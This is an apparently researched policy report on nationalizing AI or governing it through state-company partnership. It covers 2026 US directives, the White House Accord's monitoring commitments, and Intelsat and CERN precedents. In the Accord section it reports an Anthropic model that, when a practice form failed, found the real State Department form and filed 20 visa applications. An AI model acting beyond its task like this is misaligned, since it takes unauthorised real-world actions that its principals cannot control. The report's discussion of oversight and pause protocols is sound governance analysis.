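The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, but universities did much of the research and companies built and operated the large plants. General Leslie Groves led the project for the Army and controlled money, construction and security. A team at the University of Chicago built the first nuclear reactor, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory under contract. DuPont produced plutonium at Hanford, while Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

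A national AI project could therefore employ mostly private staff and still follow the precedent. But the Army built a new industry for a product with only one customer, whereas the government would now have to redirect or take over AI companies that already have data centres, investors and millions of users.

Aschenbrenner also uses the history to show how slowly governments react. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939, yet the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money. The full programme did not begin until December 1941.

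Hastings-Woodhouse draws a different lesson from the Manhattan Project. Several of its scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less careful than it should have been. Its leaders accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. The staff of a government AGI programme set up to win a race could face similar pressure to accept danger, even if the rival was further behind than they thought.

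### Fewer projects and public ownership

Some people support government control because it could reduce the number of groups with dangerous systems. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an online essay from March 2025, makes this case cautiously. Fewer groups would mean fewer chances for someone to release a badly designed system or use one to attack, and governments are usually more patient than companies. The writer also warns that state control could concentrate power in dangerous hands and lead to a more hostile race between countries. The essay does not decide whether state control would be better overall.

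Having fewer projects could lower the overall risk of catastrophe. If *n* independent projects each have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 5 percent risk per project, that is about 40 percent for ten projects and about 10 percent for two. But if rivalry between two national projects made each much less careful, the benefit would shrink, and it would disappear once the risk from each reached about 23 percent.

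Others want public ownership because they distrust private power. Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singapore bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, argued in May 2026 for nationalizing parts of the AI industry. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* summarizes their case before answering it. They worry that attackers could use advanced AI to disrupt banks and power grids or design a pathogen, and that a handful of companies could turn economic dominance into political power. They compare AI to nuclear technology, which can both supply energy and destroy cities, and which states control everywhere.

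Like Higdon, Baig and Annett point out that public money helped fund the technology. They add that the public produced the data companies use to train their models, and so should receive some of the profits. Profit-sharing alone would not prevent the attacks they fear. The state would also need authority over training and access.

Spencer Ackerman goes further than either of them, arguing in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the companies' owners should get nothing. Some readers had taken his October 2026 call for nationalization as a bailout plan, and one had told him that France paid industry large sums for its nationalizations in the 1980s. Ackerman sees the issue as one of public sovereignty and wants to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies. But that law covers contracts and supplies rather than ownership, and the owners could demand compensation under the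 Fifth Amendment.

### Seven safety features

A state that took control would still have to decide when to stop, whom to believe and what to tell its rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralized project, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

| Feature | What the project would do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Require reports at regular intervals, after large increases in computing power and whenever a listed capability appears; protect staff who dissent | Leaders learning of a danger too late |
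| Pause protocols | Let technical staff halt training at once; require evidence of safety before each new stage | Momentum carrying a dangerous project forward |
| Board oversight | Give civilian technical experts legal power to refuse training or wider use | Officials overruling safety advice or failing to understand it |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check the safety work and another estimate the chance of catastrophe | Safety methods that only appear to work, and managers who understate risk |
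| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for crises such as theft of weights, threats of war or an internal coup | A race based on false information, and improvised diplomacy |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check whether other countries obey limits on AI | An agreement to slow down that fails because nobody can check it |
| Automated research plan | Limit the authority of AI researchers and how much they may speed up the work | Development too fast for people to supervise |

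Several of these features have working precedents. Since 1959, American officials have used a system called CRITIC to send urgent warnings to the president and other leaders. In its first year, it cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar channel to report dangerous AI capabilities. As a precedent for pauses, she points to Toyota, where any worker on a production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

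Giving every member of the technical staff the power to call a halt would make it easier for a spy or a disgruntled employee to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would accept some of that risk, because getting a manager's permission could take too long if a system were escaping control. Senior staff would have to approve any halt longer than about an hour, and the board would decide whether to continue a long one.

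The hardest requirement to meet is the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear regulators, for example, can ask a designer to show that a reactor would suffer a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Developers would have to present a safety case before training a model, before any internal use and before giving it access to new systems, and could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet make a full safety case for AI far more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

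She still sees an advantage in a single project. Private developers have safety thresholds too, but Anthropic's policy has allowed it to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious competitor gets ahead. A single project could keep one set of thresholds without pressure from domestic rivals. Foreign rivals would remain, and a government that put winning above everything else might ignore the thresholds. Her safety features would therefore be poorly suited to a programme like the Commission's, whose stated purpose is to race.

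### Whether the state could simply buy what it needs

Armed forces depend on electricity, jet engines and computers, but the US government left most of each industry in private hands and bought what it needed. It kept the last few steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. A rival with the same electricity supply and ordinary engines still could not copy the bomber. General AI models may be similar. An agency could buy access, add its own data and tools, and protect only those additions. The National Security Agency, for example, has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model without owning the company.

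If a general model needs little further work to become a weapon, the comparison with electricity is weaker and the case for treating the model itself as a military secret is stronger. A spy who copied the weights would get most of what the developer had spent billions to create, and a small team might be able to adapt the model within months. The reported use of Mythos for both repair and intrusion also gives this argument some support.

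Aschenbrenner partly agrees with the objection. Like Bostrom, he compares AI companies to arms makers such as Boeing, and he expects them to develop civilian uses once the immediate danger has passed. Boeing built bombers with the military, then used the technology in its 707 airliner. The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. Private companies may make components but may never possess a complete weapon. Aschenbrenner points out that his project would be unusually private by that standard.

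### Whether the nuclear analogy works for software

The Business Times responds to Baig and Annett that a government can fence off a reactor and guard its uranium, but AI consists of code and knowledge that have already spread to universities, companies and millions of laptops. People can download capable Chinese models for free. Nationalizing American laboratories would not remove any of those copies, and the article predicts it would also make American AI slower to develop and less capable.

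The history of earlier technologies partly supports the objection. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* notes that governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and had moderate success with missiles, but failed to contain cryptography. Cryptography is the most like AI of the three, because people can copy its methods and programs at almost no cost.

The ability to train a frontier model spreads less easily than the finished software, because training takes huge numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Aschenbrenner expects only two or three leading developers to remain as costs rise into the hundreds of billions of dollars. He would still allow the release of models a couple of years behind the best. A national project on these terms would aim to control the newest systems for a limited time, so that defenders could prepare before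 others caught up.

Checking what other countries do with their chips would be difficult. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that they would find no physical trace in a data centre showing whether it had run a permitted or a forbidden computation. One possible solution is to build controls into the chips that block prohibited work. She cites one estimate that researchers could produce convincing prototypes in about 18 months of concentrated effort, and another, from a RAND study, that developing and deploying such controls would take several years. Until such controls are in place, a non-proliferation agreement for AI would be harder to enforce than the nuclear one.

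The Business Times accepts some state control. It distinguishes frontier models from the chips and data centres they run on and from the thousands of applications that use them, and concedes that Baig and Annett's argument is strongest for the frontier models. It says the state should "hold the keys" to the few systems that could cause a catastrophe. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the state must own those systems to control them.

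### The danger of a late takeover

A government that waited for clear proof of danger might take over a laboratory when disruption would do the most harm. Researchers would have to pass security checks, and some would fail or refuse. Teams from rival companies would have to combine their code and testing methods under new managers. Meanwhile, the people who best understood a dangerous model might be unable to work on it.

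Aschenbrenner accepts that a last-minute takeover would be far more chaotic, and expects that spies would have stolen the weights by then. He therefore wants the government to start a couple of years earlier, so that it has time to improve security, educate senior officials and build a working merged laboratory. But the government would then be acting on weaker evidence, and could disrupt several successful companies to guard against a system that turned out to be decades away.

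The government could also become involved gradually. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which a few officials visit each leading laboratory to follow its progress informally, and existing export laws give the companies a reason to cooperate. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that, before any centralized project begins, the government could fund research on testing for dangerous capabilities. Officials would then know the models and the staff if they later had to take control. In the meantime, the companies would still decide what to train and would have to protect the weights during the period when Aschenbrenner thinks theft is most likely.

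## The case for partnership between states and companies

Many people who expect the US government to become more involved in AI think it will do so through soft nationalization, adding one power at a time as its security worries grow and buying companies outright only as a last resort. People who predict this do not necessarily approve of it.

The case for partnership is that companies and governments each have something the other lacks. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists things the US government has that no company can copy, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, working relations with other countries, and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear device has trouble writing the test, because the details that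 matter are secret. Government weapons scientists know those details but do not have a frontier model. In a partnership, they can test the company's model together without the company losing its engineers or the government giving up its secrets. The point about secret knowledge holds even though OpenAI has an obvious interest in an arrangement that leaves it in private hands.

### Why a full takeover looks unlikely

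Cost is the most obvious obstacle to a government buyout, which would take trillions of dollars. Some developers are also part of much larger companies. Google's models, for example, run inside its search engine, office software and cloud services. A government that wanted only the laboratory would have to separate the laboratory's staff, code and data centres from the rest of the business while shareholders fought the takeover in court.

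American politicians also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and would worry about losing that lead. A narrower power is usually enough to address a particular security problem. For example, officials can set security standards if they fear that spies will steal model weights, or block a sale if they object to the foreign customer.

A government takeover is easier to imagine for a small company with one very dangerous product, because it would not disrupt a trillion-dollar business. Suppose a biotechnology start-up finds that its vaccine-design tool would also let any of a hundred laboratories make a new and lethal virus. The government could buy the company at its current valuation, restrict what the staff may publish, and ban similar research elsewhere.

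The prediction has held up so far, since the US government's involvement grew during 2026 while the leading American developers stayed in private hands. But it is hard to prove wrong, because almost any future would fit it if every contract and inspection counted as soft nationalization. Governments inspect drug factories and buy fighter jets from private firms, and nobody calls those industries nationalized. A stricter test is whether the state can overrule a company on what it trains, what it releases or who uses it.

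### What each lever lets the state decide

The main levers differ a good deal on that test.

| Lever | What the state can decide | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Priority contracts under the Defense Production Act | Whose orders a supplier fills first | What it makes for everyone else afterwards |
| Procurement | The terms on which government agencies use a model | Whether to sell to the state at all |
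| Export controls | Which foreign buyers may have chips or other controlled technology | What to train and sell at home |
| Security clearances | Who may see secret material or, under a broader rule, who may work near the weights | What those people work on |
| Testing before release | Whether a model goes on sale, if approval is compulsory | Whether to submit the model, if testing is voluntary |
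| Equity | Whatever the votes or special rights attached to the shares allow | Everything else |

The Defense Production Act is better suited to getting supplies quickly than to changing how a model behaves. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may refuse an order for something it does not normally supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. An agency could therefore get priority access to a model, or to the chips to run it, more easily than it could make the developer train a version without the usual limits. Lawyers could still argue about which of a developer's usage rules count as regular terms of sale.

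As a rule, only US citizens can hold a security clearance, and American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. If the government required a clearance for everyone who worked near a model's weights, it would indirectly decide much of the company's staffing.

These levers are stronger when used together. If US intelligence found that China had built swarms of autonomous drones that could defeat American defences, the government might offer large military contracts, insist on security clearances, require permits for the newest chips and place its own representatives on company boards. It did something comparable in 2008 with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, when their regulator took control and replaced both chief executives. Private investors kept their shares, which had lost most of their value. An AI company in that position would still have private owners, but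 the state could overrule its managers on almost everything.

### The two directives of June 2026

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with models unusually capable at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure. Because the partners' own early access comes after the government's, the public could wait much longer than a month.

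Trump had planned to sign an almost identical order on 21 May. Buntz (2026), in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that Trump cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had called him to argue that the draft's 90-day review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that some industry officials had pushed for a review of only 14 days. The only other notable change it finds from the May draft is that the agencies must also consult the commerce secretary.

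Executives fought over the length of a review they could refuse. They probably expected that refusing would hurt their companies, because the agencies that ask for access also buy AI, investigate companies and advise the president. The law firm Ropes & Gray takes a similar view in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describing the order as "voluntary in form" but stressing how much machinery it creates, including the secret benchmarks and a review window that the government manages. However, under the order's own terms, its section on frontier models cannot be read as authority to require a licence or approval to develop or release a model.

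The order places firmer duties on federal agencies. They had 30 days to prioritise defending their own computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Department of Homeland Security also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part in the clearinghouse.

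Three days later, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial AI models quickly and to buy from several suppliers. They must also make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system their staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

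This last requirement is awkward for a developer that restricts how customers use its models. A usage rule has little force if the developer cannot cut off a customer who breaks it. Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance, for example, would depend on the agency choosing to comply or a court enforcing it.

The directive also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The requirement covers subcontractors, so a developer could lose government business even if another firm resells its model. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the directive's principles to become contract terms. The directive therefore binds agencies directly but companies only through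 their contracts, so it does not bind a developer with no direct or indirect national security customers.

Another part of the directive requires agencies to form partnerships with willing developers to protect advanced AI from theft. Agencies can share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, help vet staff and improve the security of data centres. Aschenbrenner thinks companies cannot stop foreign spies without state help, and the directive lets the state provide some of that help without taking ownership. Developers can refuse it, so whether it is enough depends on how much they accept.

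Government agencies may also develop AI internally where commercial products are unsuitable, and officials had 90 days to plan for secure computing facilities. This is far less than a national project, but it could give the state experienced staff and hardware if it later wanted to start one.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The same day, Trump told agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law permits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary.

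The signatories promised four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, checking in particular that the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team will test whether the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will examine the same controls, and an independent committee of the board will receive the findings and make sure managers fix any problems.

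Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but those auditors follow common standards and answer to a regulator. AI auditors so far have neither, although the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

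To turn the promises into policy, Trump announced a task force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models. According to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

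The task force already had its first case, an accident involving an Anthropic model. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the incident.

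Officials then gave mixed signals about whether companies must report such events. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation for every AI company but named no penalty for staying silent (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). About a week later, three federal agencies published incident-handling practices, which Hoefer notes are voluntary. The next day, Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering compulsory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). Any company that wants government contracts has reason to comply with a demand from the director of national intelligence. But a company that hid an incident would still be hard to punish unless it had also broken some other law.

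Ordinary criminal law applies. Trump's order of 2 June told the attorney general to prioritise cases of people using AI to break into computers. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a separate Justice Department group, announced on 5 November, that will coordinate investigations and advise on prosecutions. Clayton says developers are responsible if their products hack a website. However, computer-crime statutes generally require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to show if a model did something its developer had not planned.

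Some officials see the partnership partly as a way to avoid legislation. On 4 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the task force, promised that it would soon publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI laboratories. He warned that without a framework that reassures the public, "535 legislators" could write a regulation that might kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. But those legislators are the elected members of Congress, and a framework that officials negotiate with six companies gives the public less say than a statute would.

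The task force met the six signatories again on 3 December and set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they intend to monitor models for unexpected access to other systems. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

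Dates make the promises easier to check, because journalists and investors can ask in January whether an auditor has started work, but the promises are still unenforceable. Nothing in the June order, the June directive or the Accord legally prevents a company from training and releasing a dangerous model. To stop that, officials would have to use some other power, such as export controls, or ask Congress for a new one.

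### Proposals for public shares

On the day he signed the military directive, Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. Buntz reports that he called the idea a partnership with the American public.

Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a more radical plan a few days earlier. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI firms, payable in shares. Like Baig and Annett, he argues that the public should benefit because AI builds on humanity's collective knowledge. When asked about the similarity, Trump said his voters' economic views were not far from Sanders's.

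In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered OpenAI's reported talks about giving the government a much smaller stake of 5 percent, which Sam Altman had suggested. Such a gift would cost OpenAI's shareholders far less than Sanders's tax, and might weaken support for the tax.

These proposals would extend the administration's existing policy of taking stakes in private companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth about $30 billion in total, some with unusual structures whose legal basis is untested in court. Earlier governments also bought shares, notably in hundreds of banks during the 2008 financial crisis, but Congress had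 passed a law that allowed it. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS News that Congress has not approved the current purchases.

The US government could next take a stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. The next day he suggested that it was probably not too late, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026). Nvidia's board had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after removing him, and CBS News describes the White House's role in his return as instrumental. If that is right, the government helped choose Nvidia's chief executive without owning any shares in the company.

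### One state as owner, customer and regulator

DeHaven compares the government to a referee with money on one of the teams. The conflict of interest grows with the stake. A public fund that held 5 percent of a company worth $1.6 trillion would lose $8 billion if a regulator delayed the company's next model and the company's share price fell by a tenth. A fund that held half the company, as Sanders proposes, would lose $80 billion. Ministers who were counting on the money might press the regulator to hurry.

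Kalash's suggestion of shares without votes would stop officials from using the shares to direct the company, but the financial loss would be just as large. A better protection would be to give the decision on release to a body whose budget and staff do not depend on the fund, and to publish its reasons where secrecy permits.

Export licences already create a similar problem. Mint reports that since January 2026, US officials have been able to approve some sales of advanced AI chips to China on condition that the government receives part of the proceeds. The government decides whether a sale is safe, but it receives money only if it approves the sale.

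The conflict can also arise when no money changes hands. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as covered. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has a reason to seek early access to the best hacking models and to keep its findings to itself. But it knows more about hacking than any other part of government, so the tests would probably be worse if someone else ran them. Allowing a civilian agency to see the NSA's results and challenge its decisions might be a reasonable compromise.

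American companies could also lose foreign customers if the US government owned part of them. In a LinkedIn post that Buntz quotes, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argued that nobody would trust such an AI company, and compared this to American distrust of the Chinese company Huawei. Even before Trump mentioned shares, Simon Mattias Koser, who co-founded the AI start-up Tzafon, thought that European companies and governments might feel more comfortable with Mistral, a French developer. He was talking about the growing links between AI and national security. If he is right, American companies may lose some trust abroad even if the government never buys a share.

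### China's mixture of private laboratories and state direction

China has moved further towards state direction while leaving most of its leading laboratories privately owned. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. These rules do not cover systems that a company develops and uses only internally, so they leave open the risk of theft or misuse before release. The state can also influence a company through a very small shareholding, as in 2021, when a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. China's example shows that a state can require checks before public release without owning the developers. It is a less useful model for democracies, because the system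 that checks for danger also enforces political censorship, and companies have few independent courts or newspapers to turn to if officials abuse it.

### Intelsat as a precedent for several states

A partnership could also include more than one government. Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global communications satellite network, is the most encouraging precedent, because the United States used it to share a strategic technology with other countries and remained its leader for years.

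Intelsat's American member, Comsat, was itself a public-private partnership. Congress created it in 1962 as a private company, which sold half its shares to telephone companies and half to the public. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. When Intelsat began in 1964, Comsat took 61 percent of the consortium and managed the satellites, while telecommunications bodies from other countries held the rest.

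Votes matched ownership, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held. The United States held 61 percent, so a proposal needed 73.5 percent to pass. This protected the smaller members because the United States needed some of their votes on important matters, although their combined 39 percent was too little to overrule it.

This arrangement was temporary. From 1969 to 1971, members negotiated permanent terms that linked each country's share to how much it used the network and capped any one member's vote at 40 percent. The United States gave up its majority as others invested more, and in return got a single global system that other countries helped pay for. Intelsat worked in this form for decades, until its members turned it into a private company in 2001.

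An AI consortium could copy much of Intelsat's structure. American developers would contribute models and staff, while allied governments or companies would buy shares and receive votes in proportion. Members' hospitals, banks and defence ministries would have guaranteed access. Bostrom's open global investment model would also give foreigners a financial stake, but an Intelsat-style treaty could guarantee them use of the system as well.

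However, Intelsat did not have to solve the hardest part of the AI problem, which is separating civilian from military use. Its members shared a civilian telephone and television network, and the United States built separate satellites for its armed forces. A general AI model cannot be divided this way, because a model that can repair a hospital's software could also be used to attack it. Intelsat's members also did not learn to build a satellite by using one, whereas a country with its own copy of the model weights could leave an AI consortium and continue alone. Members would therefore probably have to use the model through shared facilities.

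### A laboratory on the model of CERN

CERN's member states pay according to their national income, but each has one vote in the council. A small country therefore has much more formal influence there than it would have had in Intelsat.

CERN would be a poor model for dual-use AI in at least one respect. Its founding convention keeps it out of military work and requires it to publish its results. Open publication suits particle physics, where a discovery threatens nobody, but a laboratory that trained frontier models would be giving its research to attackers at the same time as defenders. An AI laboratory could adopt CERN's funding and voting rules and still keep its weights secret, but it would lose the openness that helped attract scientists from many countries to CERN. CERN's approach might work better for research that is safe to share, such as methods for testing models.

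### A US-led alliance

A narrower group of allies, led by the United States, could build the most advanced systems together. Several allies could contribute more than money. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could promise reliable supplies and agree not to support competing projects. In return, the United States could offer them a share of the profits, voting rights in the project and guaranteed access to the systems.

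Besides shares, the members would have to agree on whether any government could veto the use of a model against another country, where the weights would stay, and what would happen if the leading member withdrew. They would also have to decide how much AI the project covered. It could have the exclusive right to develop only the most dangerous systems, such as those that automate AI research, while private companies continued to sell everything else. That would make the plan cheaper and reduce opposition from industry, but it would also give companies a reason to keep describing their newest models as just below the threshold for inclusion.

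### Speed, rivals and feasibility

Intelsat's history partly supports both sides of the argument over whether international projects are too slow. Its first satellite went into orbit in April 1965, less than a year after the founding agreement. But Comsat had already started work on that satellite, and the permanent agreement did not take effect until 1973. An AI alliance could similarly begin with a short temporary treaty between a few countries and leave the details for later. But a member that had transformative AI by then would need its partners much less. A country that joined early hoping for a larger vote later would be relying on American goodwill, unless the first treaty stated when and how the votes would change.

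Excluding rivals could lead them to build competing systems. The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and set up its own organization, Intersputnik, in 1971. Even allies resisted American control. In the 1970s, the United States would launch the French and German Symphonie communications satellites only if the satellites did not compete commercially with Intelsat. The dispute strengthened European support for the Ariane rocket, which ended Europe's dependence on American launches. American limits on chip exports could also give other countries a stronger reason to build their own AI.

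Two alliances racing to build transformative AI could be dangerous as well as wasteful, whereas two satellite networks were mainly wasteful. Admitting China might reduce the pressure to race, but Chinese engineers would then work close to the model weights, and the United States would have to trust a country that it accuses of stealing American technology. Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer peaceful benefits to countries that give up rival projects could be a compromise, but only if Chinese leaders believed that the alliance would keep its promise once it was far ahead.

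The United States may also see little reason to share. Its companies already lead and can raise enormous sums without selling voting rights to allied governments. Under the June directive, the State Department is to produce a strategy for engaging allies and sharing findings about foreign AI that threatens American interests. That is much less than joint ownership, and American policy in 2026 otherwise stresses national dominance. An administration might change its mind if training became too expensive for private investors, or if it needed allies to keep restricting China's access to chips.

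Allies also have reasons to hesitate, beyond Britain's loss of access to American nuclear technology in 1946. The Netherlands can influence American AI policy today because it decides whether ASML may export its machines. If the Dutch government promised to supply those machines permanently in exchange for a few percent of the votes, it would give up some of that influence to join an organization that the United States could later leave.

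## Which model can build the system and keep it secure

Whoever leads development will have to train a frontier model and then stop thieves from copying it. Supporters of company-led development say that firms have the money, chips and engineers. Supporters of a government project answer that only a state can protect the model from another state. There is more evidence about companies than about governments, because the US government has never publicly tried to train a frontier model of its own.

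### Money

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme were cheap compared with today's spending on data centres. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that each took about 0.4 percent of US GDP a year, or roughly $100 billion in today's terms. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about seven times as much capital spending for 2026, about $725 billion, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware relayed.

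Chessen and Martell's estimate is somewhat low. US GDP is now above $30 trillion, so 0.4 percent would be at least $120 billion and the ratio would be closer to six.

The comparison also overstates the companies' advantage. Their $725 billion pays for all their data centres, including those that run email, video and advertising, and Amazon's share includes warehouses. If only a seventh of the total went to frontier AI, a state programme on the Apollo scale would match it. The total is also split among four rivals, at an average of about $180 billion each, so a single $100 billion programme would be more than half the size of the average company's share.

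A government could use privately owned chips instead of buying its own, either by directing private capacity through priority contracts or by forming a joint venture with the cloud providers, as Aschenbrenner proposes. The budget figures are therefore a strong argument against a project that starts from nothing and competes with the companies for chips and electricity, but they have little bearing on one that takes over existing data centres.

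Chessen and Martell think the United States may find it harder to expand its power supply than to stay ahead in chips, while China plans 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. Governments have a non-financial advantage in expanding the electricity supply because they control permits and much of the available land, but they can use both to help private developers as easily as a public project.

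### The government's own computers

The main American public effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that connects supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and data. The mission's challenges include some defence work, such as detecting biological threats early and designing weapons faster (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). None of this is a plan to build a general frontier model.

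The first Genesis supercomputer, Lux, opened to scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026. It has just over 4,000 AI chips, and only half of its time goes to Genesis, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Argonne National Laboratory expected a 10,000-chip machine called Equinox in 2026 and plans another, Solstice, with 100,000. Elon Musk's company xAI already had a cluster with that many chips, of an older type, in 2024. In July 2026, the nuclear weapons agency announced separate plans for two supercomputers at Los Alamos, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia chips (NNSA, 2026).

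The grants are also small. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) offers research teams larger awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost $78 million to train.

Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, said in November that funding limits its impact. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and industry another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models. But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. The four big companies plan to spend that much every 15 hours in 2026. A Senate draft would cap funding for Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $468 million.

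Even the $5 billion may not all be new money. Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on supercomputing for both government and industry, argues that the department has mostly relabelled existing funds. He points out that a $320 million package in December 2025 included programmes older than Genesis, and believes that the $293 million research call of March 2026 came out of other offices' budgets. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. Outsiders will find it hard to tell who is right until Congress passes a budget that lists the new money separately.

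Genesis is better evidence of the government's political will than of its skill. American national laboratories have run some of the world's fastest supercomputers for decades, but contractors manage the sites and private firms build the machines. AMD paid part of the cost of the Lux supercomputer. Genesis also depends on Silicon Valley for large AI computers, and its partners include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026)). It is currently a public-private partnership in which the companies provide the frontier models.

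### Staff

A government with enough chips would still need people who know how to train a model on them. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood considers this the biggest obstacle. He was responding to a 2024 proposal that the US government build its own AI at every level, from chips to applications, with affordable staff who believed in the mission. He calls this idea absurd. He thinks experts will keep leaving for industry until the government offers not only competitive pay but also a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers.

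This is one person's experience, and Lockwood works in the industry he is defending. The pay gap is real, though, because the main US federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, less than many junior researchers earn at a frontier developer. A government project could avoid that limit if a contractor employed the staff, as contractors do at the national laboratories.

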